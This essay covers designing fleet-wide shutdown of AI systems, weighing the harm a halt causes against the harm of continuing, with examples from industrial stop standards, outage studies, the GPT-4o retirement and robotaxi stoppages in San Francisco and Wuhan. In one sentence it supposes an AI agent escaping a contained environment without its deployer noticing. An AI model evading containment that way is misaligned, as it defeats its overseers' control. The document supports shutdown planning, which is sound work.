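# Designing fleet-wide shutdown for AI systems when stopping is itself hazardous

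## What it means to stop a fleet, and how stopping does harm

Switching off a chatbot window leaves the user with an unfinished answer. Halting five thousand driverless taxis at once leaves them standing wherever they happened to be, some with passengers inside. Halting a model that runs software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person, such as paying invoices) leaves an unknown number of tasks half done. The problem in designing a fleet-wide shutdown is how to stop many running copies of one AI system with a single command when stopping them can hurt people.

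Engineers of factory machines, aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked for decades on systems that are dangerous to stop, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. Stopping AI became a political issue in 2026. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) lists three bills that members of the US Congress introduced between July and September, and warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily work at organisations that have no plan for losing their AI tools.

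### The basic terms

A fleet here means many deployed copies of an AI system that share software or a control service, so that one command or one fault can reach them all. The copies can be vehicles, robots or programs with no physical body. Ten taxis on the same street are not a fleet if each comes from a different maker and has its own control centre.

The stop command is the instruction that halts all or part of a fleet, together with the machinery that carries it. Legislators and newspapers mostly call this a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies the phrase to any means by which an organisation can rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Its examples range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre, so the phrase covers very different actions. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026),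 Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who contrasts the one big switch in a factory with AI, where the switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is better understood as an ecosystem of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Kahana's description is probably more useful for fleets because it leaves room for partial stops.

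Stop harm is the harm that a halt causes, including harm from the service being unavailable afterwards. Continuing harm is the harm that a fleet does, or can be expected to do, while it keeps running. Both terms need a broader definition of harm than car engineers use. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) notes that ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, counts only physical injury and damage to health. That definition would exclude the loss caused when a payment leaves one account and never reaches the other.

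A fallback is whatever takes over when the AI system stops, such as an older model, a simpler program, another provider or a person. It has to be ready at that moment, so an employee who last did the job by hand two years ago is a weak fallback. Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, the least essential first, instead of all at once. For example, a taxi service can refuse new trips but complete the ones under way.

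### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay after halting without creating an unacceptable new danger. Stolte and colleagues define the term more generally, as any state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and add that judging this requires considering others around the system. For example, a car that pulls over after a fault forces other road users to adapt to it. They also interpret ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, as distinguishing the safe state from the minimal risk condition, the stopped, stable state a vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip. On that reading, a car can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose an unacceptable risk.

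A fail-safe system responds to a fault by ceasing its function and moving to a condition in which it stays safe. The railway air brake is the standard example. Air pressure holds the brakes off. If the pressure drops, because a pipe has burst or the train has come apart, each car brakes using its own reservoir of compressed air. This works because a train at rest is usually safer than a moving train with a fault. But stopping inside a burning tunnel can endanger the people on board, even though the brakes have worked as designed. Stolte and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's view that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

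Other systems have no harmless way to stop. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, which covers take-off and landing in poor visibility, defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the specified phases of an operation if any single component fails after a designated point. For an automatic landing in fog, that point can be the alert height. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the aircraft breaks off the approach and climbs away. Below it, the remaining equipment can finish the landing, so the approach may continue. The right response to the same fault therefore depends on when it occurs. Timing matters for software agents too, since an agent transferring money can stop cleanly before it touches an account but not between the debit and the credit.

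Stolte and colleagues put another class, fail-degraded, between these two. A fail-degraded system is still safe and still performs its function, but below its normal level. Their example is the limp-home mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver continue at reduced speed. Some engineers would also call this fail-operational, but Stolte and colleagues reserve that word for systems that lose no required performance. The stricter usage is better for fleets, because people who depend on a service need to know whether they will get all of it or only some.

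Their worked example of a car with electronic steering shows that how a failure is classified depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two motors turn the wheels. Motor A develops a fault and stops exerting force, which is a fail-safe response for motor A. Whether the car is safe depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less than that but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B cannot supply even that much, the car cannot be steered safely, even though motor A's own response was fail-safe.

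One robotaxi stopped at the kerb may well be in a safe state while four hundred stopped along the same few streets are not, so a safety case for a single vehicle does not show that stopping the whole fleet is safe.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power. The wording below follows Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, and the last column follows *Stop Category*, a reference entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor. An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor.

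| Category | What happens | Permitted when there is danger? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once (an uncontrolled stop) | Yes |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under control, with power on; then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest under control and the power stays on | No, only for a change of operating mode |

Category 0 is the crudest stop, although it sounds the safest. According to the *Glossaries* of a robot manual, an arm in a Category 0 stop may leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, independently of the others. In a Category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. Cutting the power also doesn't remove momentum, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the zone of operation while a machine coasts down. Category 1 avoids some of these problems, but it takes longer and needs a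 working control system, which is a problem if the control system is what has failed. Category 2 lets the machine resume quickly but leaves it energized when people may assume it is off.

Schneider Electric leaves the choice to a risk assessment of the particular machine. The law is similar. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and exempts machines in which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. If a stop leaves the energy on for operational reasons, the manufacturer must ensure that the stopped condition is monitored and maintained.

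These categories translate loosely to AI agents. Killing every process at once resembles Category 0. Letting each agent finish or reverse its current step before withdrawing its access resembles Category 1. Pausing agents with their memory and passwords intact resembles Category 2.

The translation is loose partly because "power" is less simple for software. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a company which controls the servers may need only to cut their power or network connection. Someone outside the company has fewer options. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup supply. Agents also have an equivalent of coasting down, since an order an agent has already placed with a supplier goes ahead after the agent is shut down.

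### Why "off" can be the start of a task

A nuclear reactor, for example, still needs cooling after it is shut down. Operators or automatic systems end the chain reaction by pushing control rods into the core, but the fragments of atoms that have already split remain radioactive and keep giving off heat, which operators cannot stop. Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at about 6 to 7% of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1% within a day. In a large plant that produces 3 gigawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at the start, and even 1% is 30 megawatts. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* therefore requires reviewers to examine the source of cooling water for a normal shutdown as well as for a shutdown after an accident.

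The stop command worked at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. When the earthquake struck, all the control rods in Units 1 to 3 went in automatically, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The site lost its outside power supply, but the emergency diesel generators started and the cooling systems ran. Then the tsunami flooded the generators and the seawater pumps. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

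The earthquake that triggered the reactor shutdown at Fukushima also cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled the backup power. A fleet designer should expect a similar combination of failures. Halted taxis need a data connection and people to move them, and halted agents need staff with access to the accounts they were working in. If the fault that prompts the stop also takes down the network or locks the staff out, the fleet will halt but nobody will be able to look after it. The comparison is limited, because engineers can use known physics to calculate decay heat years ahead, while nobody can yet do the same for the unfinished work of ten thousand agents without first finding out what it consists of.

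### Five routes from a halt to harm

Stop harm reaches people in at least five ways. The examples are invented, but ordinary.

1. The system freezes in a dangerous place. A robotaxi stops across a tram line.
2. Dependants lose a service. A clinic's telephone line goes dead because an AI model was answering it.
3. An action stays half done. An agent has deleted the old customer records and has not yet written the new ones.
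4. Many units change state together and overload something they share. Ten thousand customers' programs switch to the same backup provider within a minute, and the backup provider fails.
5. The restart fails. Agents wake up and repeat payments that staff made by hand in the meantime.

The European Union's machinery regulation already addresses many of the hazards of stopping. A machine that loses power must not drop the piece it is holding, and the doors of a lift that stops between landings must stay shut if someone could fall out. Where a machine feeds material to a tool automatically, the feed and the tool must stay coordinated when the tool stops, even by accident, so that one does not run into the other. If safety requires stopping in a particular order, the machine must have devices that enforce that order. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be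 restarted.

The regulation's clauses on stopping offer little guidance on lost services or overload, because they concern a machine and the equipment connected to it. When a factory press stops, few people outside the factory notice within the hour. Both harms come from the number of units and how many people rely on them, so a designer who borrows only from machine safety will tend to miss these harms.

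Overload also grows faster than the fleet. Suppose a recovery crew can clear 60 halted cars an hour. If 30 cars halt, the crew finishes in half an hour, the average car waits a quarter of an hour, and the waiting adds up to 7.5 car-hours. If 3,000 cars halt, the crew needs 50 hours, the average wait is 25 hours, and the total is 75,000 car-hours, which is ten thousand times as much waiting for a hundred times as many cars. For *N* cars and a crew that clears *K* an hour, the total is *N*²/(2*K*). Feldgoise and colleagues make the general point that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage.

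### Weighing stop harm against continuing harm

Let *C* be the continuing harm expected if nobody intervenes in a fleet. Any way of stopping the fleet causes some stop harm, *S*, and lets through some remaining continuing harm, *R*, because no stop takes effect everywhere at once. Stopping in that way is worth doing when *S* + *R* is less than *C*, and the best way of stopping has the lowest sum. A more abrupt halt usually lowers *R* and raises *S*.

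Feldgoise and colleagues similarly advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. They accept that a broad, disruptive stop may be justified if, for instance, an agent has escaped a contained environment without its deployer noticing. In that case *C* could be large enough to outweigh almost any *S*.

Neither *S* nor *C* is zero by default, but people have reasons to treat each as if it were. Anyone who pictures shutdown as flipping a wall switch is likely to forget *S*. Operators have a motive to play down *C*. Vermeer told Hall that shutdowns have competitive and operational costs, which discourage the use of a kill switch even where building one is trivial. Sometimes *C* is close to zero because the alarm was mistaken, and stopping then does harm for no benefit.

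*S* also includes harm from whatever people use in place of the fleet. If passengers from a halted taxi fleet get into cars with human drivers, those drivers' crashes count towards *S*, just as the crashes the fleet would have had count towards *C*. *C* depends on an incident that has not happened yet, and any estimate of it will be rough and hurried. Much of *S* can be worked out beforehand by finding out who and what depends on the fleet, and a good part of it can be reduced.

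## Working out what a stop would break

Before building a stop command, a designer needs to know what the fleet is doing, for whom, and what happens to those people when it halts. A hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system can lead to harm, provides part of the answer. Here it needs to cover the stop itself, which developers usually treat as the remedy when they analyse an AI system. The designer also needs a list of everyone who depends on the fleet.

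### A hazard analysis of the stop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this job because it covers commands as well as broken parts. It assumes that harm follows from inadequate control. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting early enough to shape the design, but also describes the method as useful for systems already in service.

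*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who can command what. Third, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would be unsafe. A hazard can arise when the command is not given, when it is given, when it comes too early, too late or out of order, or when it ends too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe situation could come about.

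Suppose a software company runs scheduling agents for 200 hospitals. When a nurse calls in sick, an agent finds a replacement, offers the shift, records the acceptance and tells the ward. The losses to avoid are harm to patients on understaffed wards and to nurses working unsafe hours. The hazards include a ward with too few nurses and a rota that doesn't match who is coming in. The company's on-call engineer can stop the agents at all 200 hospitals, while each hospital's duty manager can stop only the agents at that hospital.

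| Pattern | Example in this fleet | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the stop | A fault makes agents ignore rest limits, and nurses get back-to-back shifts all weekend | A duty manager can halt the local agents without waiting for the company |
| Someone gives it when they should not | A false alarm halts the agents at 5:30 a.m., as sick calls for the day shift come in | The engineer sees how many shifts starting soon have nobody assigned |
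| Too early, too late or out of order | The stop lands after an agent has released one nurse from a shift and before another has accepted it | The hospital receives a list of unfinished swaps before it loses access |
| Too short or too long | Agents resume while managers are still editing the rota by hand, and both fill the same shift | Agents stay halted until a manager confirms that the rota is correct |

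A competent engineer could order the stop during the 5:30 a.m. false alarm. The engineer may be in another time zone, looking at a screen that shows server load. Most agents are idle because they have sent out offers and are waiting for nurses to reply, so the load is low and the engineer concludes that this is a good moment to stop. The engineer lacks a count of unfilled shifts, which the company probably already has in its database, and better training would do little to make up for that.

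The analysis produces a list of ways things could go wrong, but it doesn't show how many wards would be short of nurses or for how long. To work that out, the designer has to find out who depends on the systems.

### The dependency inventory

A dependency inventory records who relies on the fleet, for what, how long they can go without it, what the fallback is, and whether the people who would take over can still do the work. Four invented entries for the hospital fleet might look like this.

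| Dependant | Uses the agents to | Can wait | Fallback | Last did it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care ward | Replace a nurse who calls in sick | 1 hour | Duty manager phones a list of reserve nurses | Last month |
| Outpatient clinic | Draw up next week's rota | 3 days | Clinic manager and a spreadsheet | Two years ago |
| Payroll office | Collect hours worked | Until the 25th | Pay last month's amount and correct it later | Never |
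| Temporary-staff agency | Receive requests for nurses | 2 hours | Telephone | Unknown |

A dependant is exposed when it can't wait as long as its fallback takes to start. If the intensive care ward can wait an hour, but the duty manager needs 90 minutes to find the list of reserve nurses and start calling, the ward is exposed for half an hour, however good the list is. How long a dependant can wait also depends on the date. The payroll office can wait three weeks on the 4th of the month but only one day on the 24th, so a single figure for each dependant is too crude.

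The staffing agency is the entry a designer would most easily miss. It has no contract with the software company and may not know that software sends the requests. Billing records show the company's customers but not who depends on those customers, so the designer has to ask each hospital. Logs also help because they show where and when the agents send messages.

Each fallback needs an entry for its own dependencies. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI models, cloud computing and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. When providers stated a cause for a model outage that affected developers, the most common cause was trouble at an upstream cloud company, at 27%. That figure is a rough guide at best, since 95% of the providers' status reports gave no root cause. Two AI providers that rent from the same cloud company can fail together,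 and a customer may have no way of knowing that they share it.

It is harder to establish whether people still have the skill than whether they are still employed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days and keep a diary. All ten reported that using the models had got in the way of building skills. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower quality in others. They also disliked asking colleagues for help, which matters if the fallback relies on colleagues.

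A sample of ten volunteers chosen for heavy use can't show how common this is. The participants also knew when the four days would end, which made it easy to postpone work. One said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so the study probably missed some of the work that people were least able to do unaided.

There is better evidence that workers in a different kind of job can cope when an AI system stops. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. According to Wu, the research also found that workers who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. But these workers were still handling customers' problems themselves, with help. A rota coordinator whose whole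 job has gone to agents gets no such practice. It therefore helps to record whether people still do any part of the task, as well as when they last did all of it.

### What sudden withdrawals have done to work

Estimates of how long a dependant can wait are mostly guesses, but researchers have measured what happens when a widely used AI service disappears without warning. In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until late that month.

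*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half for two business days, then recovered. Many people still quote that figure, but the researchers replaced the paper a year later.

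The newer version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in activity in Italy between the four working days before the block and the four after it, then subtracts the change in the other countries over the same days. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. However, the daily chance that a user closed an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of about 1.4%, or roughly a third.

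The study measured the loss of one product among several, for four working days, when that product was less than five months old. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working in Italy, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard, and searches for tools that get around blocks jumped. The result therefore isn't evidence that programmers can do without AI. It can't show what happens when every substitute stops as well, or when people have built their working day around the tool.

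Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms with more exposure to ChatGPT did about 9% worse on the stock market during the ban than firms with less. Share prices are weak evidence of lost work because they reflect what investors expect, including how long they think a ban will last and what the regulator might do next.

Unplanned outages offer more cases, though each is short. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined US share trading during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, gives the details: eight outages in 2023, lasting between 18 minutes and four hours, with trading volume about 10% below average. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found a fall of 5.6% among retail investors (private individuals).

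The timing of the drop is more useful to a fleet designer than its size. Trading volume did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. A delay like this is a measured value for the "can wait" column, and a fleet operator can look for similar delays in records of its own past outages. The drop does not show whether the outage harmed anyone, because an investor can often trade two hours later.

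Wu's study separates two kinds of dependence on AI that most studies combine: needing it to write new software and needing it to keep existing software running. Traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, write bots that buy and sell automatically, and the blockchain records both the release of a new bot and the trades it makes. During an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading code fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was at 66% two days later and appeared to rebound on the third day, although the confidence interval for the rebound includes no change. Over the four days there were about 15% fewer releases than expected, counting each account at most once a day. Most kinds of trading by existing bots continued at roughly the normal rate. The exception was liquidations, which are forced sales of a borrower's collateral.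 These fell, and Wu could not determine why.

The traders needed AI to change their software but not to run it. A bot has milliseconds to act and a call to a large model takes seconds, so the model can't be part of the trade. The hospital fleet, however, needs its agents running, because without them nobody fills the shift. An inventory should record which kind of dependence each entry involves, because an organisation that needs AI only to update its software can look unharmed on the first day of a stop and get into trouble weeks later, when the software has to change.

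Wu's analysis covers only outages lasting one to 24 hours, and the blockchain doesn't show which AI provider a trader used or whether the trader switched to another. People can postpone work during a short outage, and they can often switch when one provider fails. In a long stop they can't keep postponing, and if the stop covers most providers they may have nowhere to switch. Multiplying the effect of an eight-hour outage by 90 would therefore give a wrong estimate for a month, probably one that is too low for urgent services such as hospital staffing.

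### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can disrupt users' work and distress them, as well as stopping its output. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, an earlier model that many people had grown attached to. The protest became known as Keep4o. Some of the complaints were about work. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building procedures around its output, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Other users missed the model's company. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning.

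GPT-5 was available to these users as a replacement the whole time, and OpenAI said it was the better model. If someone taking inventory had checked only whether another model was available, they would have recorded no problem.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the movement's posts by theme. The largest group, with 17,335 posts or about 30% of those the researchers could classify, was about people's experiences with the model and their trust in the company. Another 11% were about the campaign itself. The counts leave out users who switched to GPT-5 and didn't care enough to post, so they can't show what share of all users suffered.

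*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 events between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used as a companion, including the removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to classify each one for signs of distress, then used a statistical model to compare the period after the event with the earlier trend. They included unrelated Reddit communities in the comparison to allow for general shifts in mood.

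After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11%, but the uncertainty range included no change. Help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while, appeared to limit the rise in expressions of loneliness. When the company offered no such help, the rise was larger by about 49% in odds, though that estimate is imprecise, with a range from 7% to roughly double. The company offered none in 22 of the 30 events.

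These results measure changes in what communities write and don't include diagnoses. The sample leans towards events that caused an outcry, because most events were included only if a negative reaction had been documented. Two weeks is also too short to show who recovers, and in a wider stop people could not move to a rival companion. The result on transition help is still useful for planning an emergency stop. An emergency may leave no time for warning, but a company can build an export tool and prepare a message to users years in advance.

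### True and exaggerated dependence

Regulators of medical devices already deal with products that are dangerous both to use and to stop using. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and release particles or chemicals into the air patients breathed. The US Food and Drug Administration told people who used the affected life-supporting ventilators at home not to stop until they had talked to a doctor. The recall went ahead, but these patients got separate instructions because going without a ventilator could kill them sooner than the foam could.

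The comparison with AI fleets is limited, because a doctor can examine one patient and arrange another machine, while a fleet operator may have an hour to deal with thousands of dependants it has never met. This is a good reason to identify the equivalent of the ventilator patients in advance. The inventory also can't simply rank dependants by size, since a small clinic with no fallback may need more protection than a large bank with three fallbacks.

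Dependants will probably overstate their need, though. A hospital that no longer employs rota coordinators has a strong incentive to say it can't lose its agents for even an hour. If most customers say the same, the company that sells the service may use the inventory to argue against ever stopping the fleet. People also raise alarms more easily when they don't have to support them with figures. Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after the public launch. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quoted a warning of possible far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks, but reported no measured harm to any of them.

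People can also exaggerate in good faith, because they judge a tool by the task in front of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that AI brought large gains in individual coding tasks but smaller gains in released software, because later steps done by humans slowed the work. A programmer who loses the tool might truthfully report a terrible week while the people who use the software notice very little.

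People can also underestimate how much a stop would disrupt. Participants in the diary study by Oh and colleagues often underestimated how long their work would take without a model, because they hadn't noticed how much it was speeding them up. A manager who says "we'd cope" may be just as wrong as one who predicts disaster, and is less likely to face questions.

Records are a better guide than opinions in both cases. If a clinic claims a limit of one hour but went six hours without the agents in March, the designer should find out what happened then. Perhaps nothing happened, or perhaps a ward sister stayed on after a night shift and phoned round until she had filled the gaps. Someone other than the dependant and the fleet's operator should check the answer, since both have an interest in it.

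It also helps to attach an obligation to the claim. A hospital that declares a one-hour limit could be required to maintain a fallback that starts within the hour and show that it works. This discourages exaggeration, but it also gives a poor hospital a reason to overstate how long it can wait. For services where a mistake could kill someone, the regulator or the operator should probably help pay for the fallback, so that services aren't penalized for admitting they need one.

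## Choosing a safe state for vehicles and robots

Every vehicle or robot in the fleet has to end up in some state after a stop command. For a road vehicle, engineers call that state the minimal risk condition and the movement that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre. How safe a state the vehicle can reach depends on where it is and which of its systems still work.

### Four ways to stop a driverless car

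| Option | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and hazard lights | Expressways, tunnels, junctions and tram lines |
| Pull over | Sensors, steering and a free stretch of kerb or hard shoulder | Streets with full kerbs, roads with no shoulder, and crashes that leave someone under the car |
| Finish the trip | A driving system that can be trusted for several more minutes, a passable route and enough charge | Gridlock, closed roads and faults in the driving software |
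| Drive to a depot | The same for longer, and a depot with free space and power | Regional power cuts, and fleets that all return at once |

Stopping in the lane needs the least working equipment, so a car can do it when almost everything else has failed. This makes it a sensible last resort for one car. It also means that a fault serious enough to affect a whole fleet will tend to make the cars stop in their lanes, which blocks more road than any other option.

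The options lower in the table leave the car in a better place, but more has to go right on the way. On 4 July 2026, Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic around San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. Several ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. Those cars had been able to drive normally, but a plan to finish the trip or return to the depot would still have failed.

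The reason for the stop matters as much as the street the car is on. If a company halts its taxis because someone has stolen customers' payment details, the cars can still drive safely and should normally finish their trips. If it halts them because a software update makes them misread red lights, every junction they cross adds to the danger, and they should get out of traffic within a block or two. A stop command with one built-in response can't suit both cases, so the command needs to include the reason for the stop, or at least a limit on how much further the car may drive.

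A car can in principle pull over without any link to its control centre, because its sensors and maps are on board. But some designs make a car wait for a remote worker's approval, or stop at once if it loses the link. Two mass stoppages that nobody ordered show the consequences of these designs, and roughly what an ordered halt would do to a city.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

One Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes, and it stays stopped until the answer comes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the system worked for the first few hours.

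At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to depots in waves. Waymo (2026) gave these times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of passenger services. In a footnote relevant to any design that relies on depots, Waymo adds that it had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

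Suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets. The city's transport agency counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, according to the agency's filing to the commission, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). This doesn't prove that the order to park made things worse, because people may report a car long after it has stopped, and the streets were in disorder anyway.

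The effects on emergency services are better documented. At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came upon an immobile car near Natoma and 7th Streets and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. a building fire brought crews to the Grant Avenue area, where another Waymo car blocked one of the units. The city messaged operators that same minute to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher who had called Waymo to have the car removed was still on hold.

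Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, very few of which concerned robotaxis. SFMTA recorded seven cases in which Waymo cars blocked public transport, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. These figures are probably too low, since staff responding to an emergency put that work ahead of recording delays. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency without an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

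Published counts of the stoppage differ widely, mostly because people confuse stops with cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That can't be right if Waymo's filing is accurate, because it lists only 829 cars in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m. The filing lists 1,593 stops, almost two per car on average. California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo said that some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had really needed help.

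After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 64 cases, someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA reports at least 63 such cases. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted and whether anyone was inside, but Waymo gave no durations or passenger counts. It said that it generally tells riders to stay belted in their seats but lets them leave if they judge it best.

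Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so cars there send fewer requests. These changes should make the same failure less likely, but they help less when a city's cars have already stopped for another reason. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for its hotline staff, but would not disclose how many cars each remote worker looks after or when it would have more capacity. Supervisors were not convinced the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

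### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, China. Cars began to stall in the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and some left passengers stranded on an expressway. Police said that a system failure was the likely cause and that nobody was hurt.

No full official count has appeared, and the police said in their notice only that many cars had stopped. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 in a video, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a retrospective from the Chinese news site Phoenix, puts the number at 80 to 100. About a hundred is a fair estimate, but it is much less well supported than the San Francisco figures, which Waymo chose to disclose in a formal filing to its regulator.

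The same retrospective attributes the halt to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the minimal risk routine and made each car stop where it was. If this is right, the routine worked as its designers intended. Stopping is usually considered cautious for a single car that has lost its supervisor, but about a hundred cars stopped on the same evening. Some were on ring roads and elevated roads where following drivers did not expect a stationary car, and several drivers ran into the back of them. Baidu has never confirmed this explanation. Five months later it had still not published the specific cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

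Some passengers got help much faster than others. One rider's screen showed a message to stay belted and expect staff in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the rider pressed the emergency button, got through within seconds and got out through a door that opened normally. Another pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A passenger on an elevated road waited nearly two hours before traffic police helped.

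A passenger who stays in a stopped car risks a rear-end collision, but getting out on an expressway may be more dangerous. Because neither choice is safe everywhere, the passenger needs advice from someone who can see where the car is. The passenger must be able to reach that person without relying on the communication link whose failure stopped the car. A voice line over an ordinary mobile network would work if enough people were available to answer calls.

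Police officers and Baidu staff emptied the cars one at a time and towed them away. The last passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April, according to TechNode (2026). The public accounts record no delay to ambulances or fire engines, but the company and the city have published so little that this is weak evidence that none occurred.

Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day, and the city's transport bureau opened an investigation. Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide a few weeks later. This blocked companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities. Authorisations resumed by late July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan at the start of August,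 four months after the halt, and only in outer districts. Anyone who had come to rely on the service went without it for those four months, far longer than the hours it took to clear the roads.

### The Cruise collision

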